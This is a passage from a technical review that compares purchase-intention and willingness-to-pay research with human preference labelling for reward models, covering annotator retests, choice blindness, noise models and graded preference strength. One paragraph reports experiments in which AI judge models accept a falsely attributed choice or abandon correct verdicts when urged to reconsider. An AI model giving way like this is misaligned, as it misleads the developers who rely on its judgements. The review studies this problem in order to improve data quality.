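*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997) examines what makes intentions more or less accurate. Morwitz's later review lists product type, experience with the behaviour and the time before the purchase among the factors that affect accuracy.

Intentions to buy really new products are less reliable than intentions to buy improved versions of familiar ones. Alexander (2008) found in three field studies that people followed through less often on the really new products, and that the difference grew with time. People who meant to buy a familiar kind of product were also more likely to have made a concrete plan. Sun and Morwitz's household data fit this pattern. In their statistical model, the average household had a 4.78 per cent chance of overstating its intention to buy a car. For computers, it had a 13.25 per cent chance of wrongly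 naming months 7 to 12 and a 3.91 per cent chance of wrongly naming the first six months. Computers were newer and more fashionable than cars at the time, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from newness alone.

A longer wait leaves more time for plans to change. Of the households that expected to buy a computer within six months, 62 per cent did. Of those that expected to buy in months 7 to 12, only 32 per cent bought in that period, although a few had bought earlier. The households that named a later date may have been less serious from the start, so the wait itself may explain only part of the drop.

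Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found that purchases of durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators, rose in a straight line with stated intention. For branded packaged goods, they found a threshold, so a step up the scale corresponds to a different change in purchases above it than below it. A single straight-line correction for both kinds of goods would therefore mispredict purchases of packaged goods.

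Experience can make intentions better or worse predictors of behaviour. Sun and Morwitz estimate that the correlation between a household's true intention and its purchase was 0.74 for cars and 0.54 for computers, and they attribute this partly to cars being a mature product. But when people do something often enough, their intentions may no longer predict whether they do it. Ji and Wood (2007), in *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, followed consumers over time and found that those with strong habits kept buying fast food, watching television news and taking the bus regardless of what they said they intended.

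The survey itself may also change the gap between intentions and behaviour. Sun and Morwitz cite studies in which people who had answered an intentions survey were later more likely to buy than similar people who hadn't. The effect is weaker for products that people already know well. If being asked makes people buy more, a researcher who follows up only the people surveyed will find a smaller gap than exists in the rest of the population.

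### Stated and real payments

To find out what people will really pay, economists need a method that gives them no reason to lie. In one common design, participants name the most they would pay for a product, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. Anyone whose figure is at least as high as the drawn price has to buy at that price. Participants have no reason to misstate their maximum, because a lower figure can't make the product cheaper and may lose them a good deal, while a higher one may force them to pay more than the product is worth to them. The hypothetical version asks for the same figure, but nobody has to buy anything. Hypothetical bias is the ratio of the average stated amount to the average real one, so a ratio of 1.5 means that people overstate by 50 per cent.

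*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined results for private goods and services, which people buy for themselves. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) also included public goods, such as environmental protection, but only used studies that elicited stated and real values by the same method. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) had the largest collection of the three.

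| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21 (from logarithms) | not given |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

The average overstatements range from 21 to 160 per cent, but much of the disagreement comes from a few extreme results. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest ratios average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54, so the type of average makes a big difference. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 10. The ordinary mean is 2.92 and the median is 1.2. Averaging the logarithms and converting back, which is roughly what Schmidt and Bijmolt did, gives 1.77. They also gave more weight to precise results and dropped two outliers, which they describe as overstatements by factors of eight and nine.

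Atozou and colleagues' figures mix plain hypothetical questions with ones designed to reduce overstatement, for example by warning people about it or asking how certain they are. The mean ratio was 1.42 (median 1.08) with such techniques and 2.52 (median 1.58) without them. For a plain hypothetical question, an overstatement of between 20 and 60 per cent seems typical. The widely repeated factor of two or three is an average that a minority of studies pull upwards. Those studies still matter, because Murphy and colleagues looked for a pattern in the very large ratios and found none, so a researcher can't tell in advance whether a new study will produce one.

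The meta-analyses also disagree about what makes the bias larger. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias when the same people answered both the hypothetical and the real question, and less among students. Murphy and colleagues found the opposite on both points. Earlier meta-analyses that Atozou and colleagues reviewed variously found that private goods reduced the bias, increased it or made no significant difference. Atozou and colleagues suggest that previous researchers went wrong by treating several results from one study as independent. Murphy and colleagues point out that there is no accepted theory of hypothetical bias for choosing which factors to include in the analysis, and their own results changed depending on which factors they included.

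### Direct questions and repeated choices

Researchers can also estimate willingness to pay without asking people to state it. In the most common indirect method, choice-based conjoint analysis, participants choose repeatedly among products that differ in several features, including price. If someone keeps choosing the more expensive camera with the better lens, the researcher can estimate how much the lens is worth to them. This is pricing research's closest equivalent to a pairwise label, because the researcher sees only choices and has to infer the values behind them.

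Schmidt and Bijmolt's meta-analysis found that direct questions measure willingness to pay more accurately than indirect methods, such as asking people to choose among products. For an everyday product, their model predicts that direct questions overstate real willingness to pay by 9 per cent and indirect methods by 19 per cent. For specialty goods, which buyers take unusual trouble to find and compare, the figures are 28 and 40 per cent. Many academics had expected the opposite, and one pricing textbook that Schmidt and Bijmolt quote calls the results of direct questioning "at best useless". Choosing among products resembles shopping, and it doesn't push people to think about price alone or tempt them to name a low figure in the hope of influencing what shops will charge.

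Schmidt and Bijmolt propose two reasons, neither of which they tested. People may make their first choice more or less at random and then keep their later choices consistent with it, so their answers look orderly without reflecting what the product is worth to them. They may also compare the prices on the screen and pay little attention to how high they are overall. Conjoint studies also have technical weaknesses, since they can usually show only a few prices and the researcher has to estimate the values between them.

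Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choices. This appears to contradict Schmidt and Bijmolt, partly because the two papers classify questions differently. If a researcher names a price and asks whether the participant would pay it, Murphy and colleagues count that as a choice, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. A quarter of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons used this format. Yes-or-no questions about one price may well produce less bias than long series of product comparisons. Schmidt and Bijmolt had only 30 comparisons that used indirect methods, so their ten-point difference is suggestive but far from settled.

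### Why the bias grows with the value of the good

A person who doesn't have to pay can ignore their budget. This hardly matters for a pint of strawberries, which almost anyone can afford, but someone asked about an expensive camera may name a price they could never pay. For this reason, Schmidt and Bijmolt expected the bias to grow with the product's value.

Murphy and colleagues found a strong relationship of this kind. Their simplest equation, which uses natural logarithms of the amounts in dollars, is

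log(real value) = 0.199 + 0.498 × log(stated value) + 0.046 × log(stated value)²

The equation predicts that the ratio of stated to actual payment rises with the amount stated. If people state an average of $7.18, it predicts that they will pay $3.89, a ratio of about 1.8. If they state $26.55, it predicts $10.24, a ratio of 2.6. If they state $100, it predicts about $32, a ratio of just over 3.

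But this equation relates the bias to the stated value, and overstating raises the stated value. If two studies ask about the same mug, worth $10 to everyone, and participants say $10 in one study and $30 in the other, the second study has both the higher stated value and the larger bias. Some of the relationship would therefore appear even if people exaggerated no more about expensive goods than about cheap ones.

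Schmidt and Bijmolt compared the bias with what people really paid, which avoids this problem, and found a much weaker effect: the ratio rose by only 0.02 per cent for each extra dollar of value. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066), and value dropped out of their simplified model. Their comparison may err in the other direction, because a real value that is too high by chance makes the ratio look smaller. The finding about specialty goods was much firmer. They raised the ratio by about 17 per cent compared with everyday products, and Schmidt and Bijmolt think this is because people find it harder to judge how useful such goods will be. Difficulty of judgement may therefore matter at least as much as price.

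### What this suggests for preference labels

None of these studies involved AI responses, so their implications for preference labels are inferences. The pattern of where answers are least reliable might apply to preference labels, but the numbers don't, since dividing every reward score by 1.21 or by two would leave the ranking of responses unchanged.

If labels follow that pattern, they should predict later behaviour less well when the task is unfamiliar to the annotator, the result is hard to judge and the consequences arrive late. An annotator comparing two pasta recipes probably has a fair idea which people will like. Someone comparing two explanations of how to draw down a pension may have no experience of the subject, and the user won't know for years which was better. A developer with a limited budget for follow-up should therefore spend more of it on the pension answers. However,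 the purchase research doesn't show which of the two explanations the annotator is likely to overrate.

Armstrong and colleagues list conditions under which intentions predict behaviour well, and preference labels can be checked against them. The event should be important, and the respondent should have a plan, be able to carry it out and be unlikely to learn anything that changes it. The respondent should also be the person who decides, and should report correctly. A programmer who accepts a suggested edit during their own work meets most of these conditions. A paid annotator judging medical answers for strangers has no plan to act on either answer, won't be the one deciding, and might well change their mind after talking to a doctor. Such labels probably predict what users do less well than the average intention predicts behaviour.

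The arithmetic of unplanned purchases also applies to reaction buttons. Meta's users leave a heart on about 0.1 per cent of messages. Suppose that 90 per cent of the messages with hearts were helpful, and 30 per cent of the rest. Of 100,000 messages, 90 helpful ones would have a heart and 29,970 would not. A developer who treated a missing heart as a sign of failure would misjudge nearly all the helpful messages, even though a heart would be good evidence that a message was helpful.

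Purchase research is a poor guide to the distortion caused by text optimised to win approval, because households answering a survey about cars aren't reading such text. In the *RLHS* shopping experiment, learning the outcome lowered satisfaction only with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Newness, price and delay can't explain that difference, because both chatbots helped with the same shopping tasks. A developer should therefore expect the gap to vary with the style of the response as well as its subject, and to change whenever the model is retrained.

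The conjoint results are a reason to treat evidence of consistency with caution. If people can make a first choice almost at random and then stick to it, an annotator may apply the same rule to hundreds of pairs even if that rule has little to do with what users value. Checking the annotator's labels against each other wouldn't reveal this.

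## Testing whether the labels hold a stable preference

If an annotator picks A today but would have picked B tomorrow, for no reason connected with the responses, the label doesn't reflect a stable preference that could be calibrated. A developer should test for this before paying for a calibration sample, because the test needs extra labels but no record of behaviour. Annotators who pass can still be wrong about what users value.

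### Comparing annotators with themselves

The basic method is to ask the same person the same thing more than once and count how often the answers match. The developer can show a pair again unchanged, reword the question, or swap the positions of the two responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items exactly. They advise separating the repeat from the original by at least 20 other items, and preferably by a break between sessions, so that annotators don't just remember their first answer. In their costed example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, and repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

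The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator is too low to judge an individual. If an annotator gives the same answer 70 per cent of the time in the long run, their match rate over 20 repeats could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent by chance, and someone answering at random would average 50 per cent. Over 100 repeats, the number in the costed example, the range narrows to between 61 and 79 per cent.

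A reworded question must keep the original meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues would accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a substitute for "Is this response helpful?" They would reject "Is this response accurate and complete?" as a substitute for "Is this response accurate?" because it adds completeness as a criterion.

Swapping the positions of the two responses reveals position habits that exact repeats miss. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will choose the same response on every exact repeat, but the other one whenever the positions are swapped. People may not know they have such a habit. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason.

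In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and rated some pairs of identical responses. Reversing every repeat saves labels, but if an answer changes, a developer can't tell whether the delay or the new order caused it, so some repeats should keep their original order. Identical pairs would be useful in a preference task too, since an annotator who keeps choosing the left one can't be responding to quality.

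Repeat labels can also distinguish a mixture of firm preferences and guesses from a mild preference that everyone shares, even when both give 75 labels in 100 for A. Suppose 100 people label the same pair twice. If 50 firmly prefer A and 50 guess, about 75 people will repeat their answer, because everyone in the first group and half of the second will do so. If all 100 have the same mild preference, the expected share who repeat their answer is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent.

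### Why an answer changes

Survey researchers found this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964, Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many of the answers seemed to be "non-attitudes", given by people who had no opinion on the issue. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator scored the same chatbot exchange 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them and offered to help.

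Other answers are constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Another annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same chatbot response, a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model. The response could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time. Such a score contains some information, but it may not predict what the same person would say in another setting.

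Repeating the same comparisons won't reveal that annotators read the criterion differently. If a user has just lost their job, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative will keep picking the list of unemployment benefits, and one who takes it to mean supportive will keep picking the sympathetic response. To find these differences, a developer can interview annotators about how they understood the instructions, or look for items on which two groups disagree even though they agree on similar ones.

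### What Ghafouri and colleagues found

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

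The researchers used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent). A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gave 54.9 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the original 19.9 per cent.

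The two main percentages probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and an identical response. In almost all the others, the responses differed, so one may have deserved a higher score. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. They also applied a stricter test, which counted gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and, for the other pairs, gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. By that test, 78 of the 673 comparisons (11.6 per cent) were inconsistent.

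They looked more closely at the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a genuine view that was still forming. The other four seemed to be mistakes. In one of these, an annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words.

The sample is small, and the classification depended on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so they unsurprisingly put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, in that category. Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats in the usual sense. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, and short replies could be identical. A participant who saw the same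 sentence twice on one screen may have scored the copies differently because the task seemed to call for different scores.

Neither dataset tests pairwise labels directly. Someone who scores every reply 20 points lower on a bad day looks inconsistent but still chooses the same reply from each pair.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how inconsistency affects majority judgements. They compared how much each PluriHarms annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper reports that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority harm judgement for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, 17 of 150 judgements (11 per cent) flipped when only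 the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Together, the two counts make 19 per cent, so the published figure may combine them.

This measure is a poor substitute for a retest. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts of every degree of harm, so an annotator who distinguishes mild from severe prompts on a theme can appear less consistent than one who condemns them all. Removing the annotator who draws that distinction would make the panel stricter without making it more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model performs better after this filtering.

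### Retests of pairwise labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this more directly. Ten people returned after three days to compare the same responses to their own ChatGPT queries, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. Preferences they first called strong lasted more often than slight ones (74 against 59 per cent), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Participants could also say that the responses were about the same, so some of them may have lost a preference rather than reversed it. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, and preferences might be less stable for ordinary pairs.

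Individual judgements are still far from random. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had a language model simulate each of them from their profiles. The simulations matched people's individual judgements far less well than people matched their own. If people had been choosing at random, they would not have matched their own judgements better than the simulations did.

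Averages can also be reliable when individual labels aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measured preferences about advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. Reliability was 0.975 when the responses marked the ads as ads and 0.966 when they didn't, where 1 means perfect agreement. Random mistakes cancel in such averages, but a habit the labellers share, such as favouring longer responses, would show up in both halves.

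The reworded prompts in PluriHarms illustrate both possibilities. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average moved by only 1.1 points. For two versions of a request to override a reactor's safety systems, 24 per cent changed their score by more than 30 points, and the average moved by 14.9 points. More annotators would make the software average more precise but wouldn't remove the effect of the wording on the reactor average.

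### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether annotators notice when somebody switches their answer. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. They failed to object in 182 of 200 cases (91 per cent). One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between faces.

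The experiment shows that asking annotators to confirm or justify a label is a poor way to check it, because they may defend a label they never gave. In 42 of the 200 cases, the explanation fitted the substituted response, and in 71 it was too vague to fit either. In 69 cases it fitted the response the person had originally chosen, which suggests that they had a reason and remembered it. The experiment doesn't show that people would have labelled the pair differently on another day, because the switch came after the choice.

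AI judges need checks too. Wu calmly told fifteen of them that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. The judges often caught the error from their own written reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only its choice, without reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the judge to reconsider, the median rate of giving in across thirteen judges was 91 per cent. AI judges can also change their verdicts when nobody challenges them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges evaluated the same pairs repeatedly. They were almost perfectly consistent on many of the 29 questions, but GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56 per cent on one reasoning task.

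Wu's last experiment measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons, switched some of the labels at random and trained models on the result. Switching 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses in a model with 86 million parameters. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved when 33 per cent were switched. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, fell much less. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels switched and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent. It reached chance only at 50 per cent, when the labels contained no information.

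The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If 80 of 100 annotators pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 1.39. If a fifth of the labels are then switched at random, about 68 will favour A, and the gap falls to 0.75. The gap almost halves, but A still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct.

Lowering β would make up for a uniform shrinkage, but Wu found uneven damage. At 30 per cent corruption, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. It also mattered which labels were wrong. Switching the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the narrowest gaps reversed the smaller model's ranking of 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 23 per cent for the pairs with the widest gaps. Annotators are presumably also least sure about pairs with narrow gaps, so real errors may do more harm than the same number of random ones.

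These findings don't show how many real labels are wrong. The 91 per cent is the share of switches that people missed, and nobody switches labels in an ordinary annotation project. A developer needs a retest to find out how unstable the labels are, even if pairwise accuracy is good.

### Effects of the rater's own state

Annotators might also judge differently when they are tired or distressed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that validate the user immediately and delay practical advice. If they do, a reward model could learn to favour such responses for all users.

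Suppose a fifth of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. The overall share choosing it then rises by 3 points, say from 50 to 53 per cent, which raises the fitted gap from 0 to 0.12. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions does not remove this shift. It also adds less information than hiring independent annotators would, because colleagues who share working conditions tend to make the same errors. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

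Further training can enlarge a small shift. In the ideal case, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the validating response by exp(0.12/β), which is about 3.3 for an invented β of 0.1.

No data yet support the hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain is about content moderators and safety labellers, and little is about people who rank chatbot responses. The central prediction is that annotators prefer validating responses more as their exposure to disturbing material grows, but only companies and their contractors hold the records needed to test it. The proposed pilot study, using 200 prompts and three versions of a public model, would test only whether the measures of emotional style work, not whether annotators' distress caused a model's style.

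A company with its own annotators could run a more direct test by showing them the same pairs early and late in a shift, in random order, and comparing days with more and less disturbing material. This would need few extra labels if the company already repeats items.

### Whether a better noise model is enough

A statistician might object that none of this requires special checks, because a richer model of annotators' errors could absorb them. For example, a developer could extend the Bradley-Terry formula to

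P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[k × (r_A − r_B) + b]))

where k is how sharply a particular annotator responds to differences in score and b is that annotator's tendency to choose the response on the left, with its sign reversed when A is on the right. Someone who ignores the responses and has no position habit has a k and a b of zero. Someone who always picks the left-hand response has a very large b.

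Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but reply that different kinds of bad label need different treatment. Unlike a non-attitude, a label that depends on the wording may still be informative as long as the wording stays the same. They add that the errors in PluriHarms lean towards leniency, which an ordinary noise model handles badly.

The claim about leniency is weak because it relies on a doubtful measure of steadiness. But the objection has a more basic problem, since a noise model can only estimate what the data reveal. One label per annotator on a pair doesn't separate mild preferences from guesses. Repeated labels help, and a noise model is a sensible way to use them. Neither will expose a bias that every annotator has all the time. To detect one, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels, such as what users later did.

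### Deciding what to do with each label

A developer can't screen out inconsistent people in advance, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Inconsistency also persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest setting the threshold based on how often attentive people make mistakes on pairs from the same task that have an obvious answer.

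Dropping labels changes whose views the reward model learns, and it can remove a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences after its retest, which left 291 of 821 judgements. Downweighting is less drastic. Halving the weight of every label on a pair only reduces the pair's influence on the scores of similar responses, and doesn't change the best-fitting score gap for that pair on its own.

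The rules in the table are a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested them together on a reward model. Labels in the last row are ready for calibration, and their match rate helps estimate the reliability that Morrison's model of purchase intentions requires.

| Result of the checks | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's answers match at about the rate of chance, even on obvious pairs and over many repeats | Guessing or carelessness | Drop that annotator's labels |
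| Most annotators change their answers on the same item, and the responses hardly differ | Non-attitudes | Drop the item |
| Answers change when the question is reworded | Constructed preferences or an unclear question | Ask again with a more specific criterion |
| Annotators repeat their own answers, but groups of them disagree | Different readings of the criterion, or different values | Interview some of them and ask again with a clearer criterion; keep the labels if the disagreement remains |
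| Answers often follow the position of the response | A position habit | Ask again in both orders, or downweight if that costs too much |
| Answers match more often than chance but not reliably, with no pattern in the changes | A weak preference | Downweight, and keep the contradictory answers as well |
| Answers match across repeats, rewordings and swaps | A stable preference, though possibly a mistaken one | Keep |

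## Measuring how strong a preference is

Even a perfectly stable label records only which response the annotator preferred. Economists call such data ordinal because they give only an order. Cardinal data also give the size of the difference, in units that a researcher can add up. Prices are cardinal, since five improvements worth $1 each are worth the same as one worth $5.

### What a bare choice hides

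When 98 in 100 annotators prefer a response without a spelling mistake, the best-fitting score gap is 3.89. The gap is the same when 98 in 100 prefer a response without a dangerous medical error, so a reward model treats the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this comparison in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that developers have been collecting the wrong kind of data.

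They also give an example with three prompts. On a medical prompt, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes. On the other two, B's answers are slightly better written. Suppose avoiding the error is worth $100 and each improvement in the writing is worth 20 cents. B wins two of the three comparisons, but its advantage is worth only 40 cents in total. If annotators agree as strongly as in the spelling example, a reward model puts A ahead by 3.89 points on the medical prompt and B ahead by a total of 7.78 points on the other two, so it rates B as the better model.

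The strength of a preference matters because training can't produce the best answer to every prompt. If it could, the order of the responses would be enough. A language model has limited capacity and developers penalise it for straying from its starting point, so getting better at one kind of prompt can make it worse at another. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test pairs while they trained a model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of those pairs may have had bad labels, but the result suggests that training makes trade-offs.

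### Why more comparisons don't solve the problem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred model from those that training could produce. Their proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives better medical advice and model B writes better poems. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their labels are identical, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. An algorithm that uses only the labels has to choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

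The theorem shows that an algorithm that uses only choices can't always be right, but it can still be right most of the time. The theorem also assumes that a preference completely determines the label. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the impossibility by inferring the size of a gap from how often people disagree. Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, and that people can agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference.

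Another of their arguments against Bradley-Terry is weaker. They found that the payments people stated for better responses didn't follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the errors people make when judging a given pair, not for how the true gaps vary from one pair to another.

A developer could also set priorities without asking annotators about strength, for example by counting every medical comparison ten times. This would help balance medicine against poetry, but it would give a misspelled drug name the same extra weight as a fatal dose. To distinguish between those two errors, the developer needs to measure preference strength for each pair. The table compares four options.

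| Measure | What the annotator does | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded label | Says whether the better response is slightly or much better | Usually one more click | The steps have no fixed size, and "much better" covers everything from a poor answer to a deadly one |
| Purchase probability | Gives the chance of a later action on a scale from 0 to 10 | One question, with instructions and practice | Measures how likely the action is, which may not match how much is at stake |
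| Response time | Nothing extra | Almost none, because software can record it | Also depends on reading speed, length and how easy the difference is to see |
| Stated willingness to pay | Names the most they would pay for the better response | About 6 to 10 per cent more time per label | Nobody has to pay |

### Graded labels

Graded labels are the most common measure of strength in reward modelling. To train on them, a developer has to turn words such as "slightly better" into numbers. Llama 2's developers did this by requiring a larger score gap for a stronger preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) instead multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of its label.

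The multiplied loss gives a smaller penalty than the margin loss when the reward model ranks a pair correctly but with too small a gap, and a larger penalty when it seriously reverses the ranking. Suppose an annotator rates A as much better than B, which counts as 3. If the model scores A one point higher, the loss is 2.13 with a margin of 3 and 0.94 with the multiplied loss. If the model scores B three points higher, the losses are 6.00 and 9.15, respectively.

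Multiplying the loss also gives less weight to slight preferences, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that annotators make more errors on those. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is consistent with this, since slight preferences lasted less often than strong ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also used the multiplied loss, citing the earlier finding that it worked better than a margin or the ordinary loss.

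All these numbers are guesses about what the words mean. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses equally spaced margins by default, so the step from level 1 to level 2 counts the same as the step from level 2 to level 3, although annotators may not use the words that way.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the steps from the data. Their model places thresholds along the range of possible score gaps, and an annotator's answer depends on where the gap falls, with some random error. The chance that the answer is at or below a given level is

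P(answer at or below the level) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[threshold above that level − score gap]))

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.5 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 4 for "much better", with matching negative thresholds when B wins. If A's score is one point higher, the model predicts that 35 per cent of annotators will call A slightly better, 22 per cent better and 5 per cent much better. It predicts that another 20 per cent will call the responses about equal and 18 per cent will prefer B. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the annotators' actual answers as probable as possible.

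Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their best method, which used the same thresholds for A and B, had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Older methods with hand-picked numbers scored highest in four of the other five. On a test set of 448 pairs, the new method predicted the exact answer on a seven-level scale 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. The best of the older methods, with thresholds added after training, came within one level 49 per cent of the time.

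Compared with a reward model trained on choices alone, the new method reduced the number of ranking errors on one benchmark from 433 to 282. Among the pairs each model ranked wrongly, the average gap in favour of the worse response fell from 3.83 points to 0.50. This second result is harder to interpret because the two models' scores may not be on the same scale. Dividing every score by seven would shrink the gap about as much without changing the number of errors, and the new method includes a penalty on large thresholds that probably keeps its scores small.

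The learned thresholds can correct exaggeration that is consistent across all pairs. If all annotators say "much better" when they mean "better", training can move the thresholds to compensate. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one level, and performance hardly changed even when they shifted every label. The thresholds can't correct for annotators who exaggerate only about certain kinds of response, because the same thresholds apply to every pair.

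*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes fewer assumptions. Its method compares pairs labelled by the same person and trains the reward model to give a larger gap in scores to the pair with the stronger preference, without specifying how much larger. The paper tests it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers marked each preference as slight or clear. Using those marks raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414).

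Agreement between annotators worked much better. Each pair in MultiPref has four labels, and ranking pairs by how closely those labels agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points. It also matched the ordinary method with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But agreement isn't necessarily a good measure of importance, since annotators may all agree about a spelling mistake. Agreement helps a reward model recognise the better response by identifying reliable labels. Benchmarks like this one test that ability, but not whether the model gives a medical error more weight than a spelling mistake.

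### Juster's purchase probability scale

Market researchers had a similar problem with yes-or-no questions about buying plans. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), Juster noted that such surveys classed 70 to 99 per cent of households as not intending to buy. Some of these households would almost certainly not buy and others had a fair chance of buying, but their answers were identical.

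To address this, Juster asked people how likely it was, all things considered, that anyone in the family would buy the product within a given period. People chose from eleven answers, each with a description and a number. The top answer, 10, was "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", 5 was "fairly good possibility (5 in 10)" and 0 was "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)". In July 1964, the US Census Bureau asked this question to a random sample of households that had just answered an ordinary survey of buying intentions. Six months later, it asked them what they had bought.

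The probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases between households as the intentions did. Once Juster knew a household's probability, its stated intention added almost nothing. Neither measure explained most of the variation, but even perfect probabilities couldn't have done so. If two households each have a 50 per cent chance of buying a car and only one buys one, the correct probability is still the same for both.

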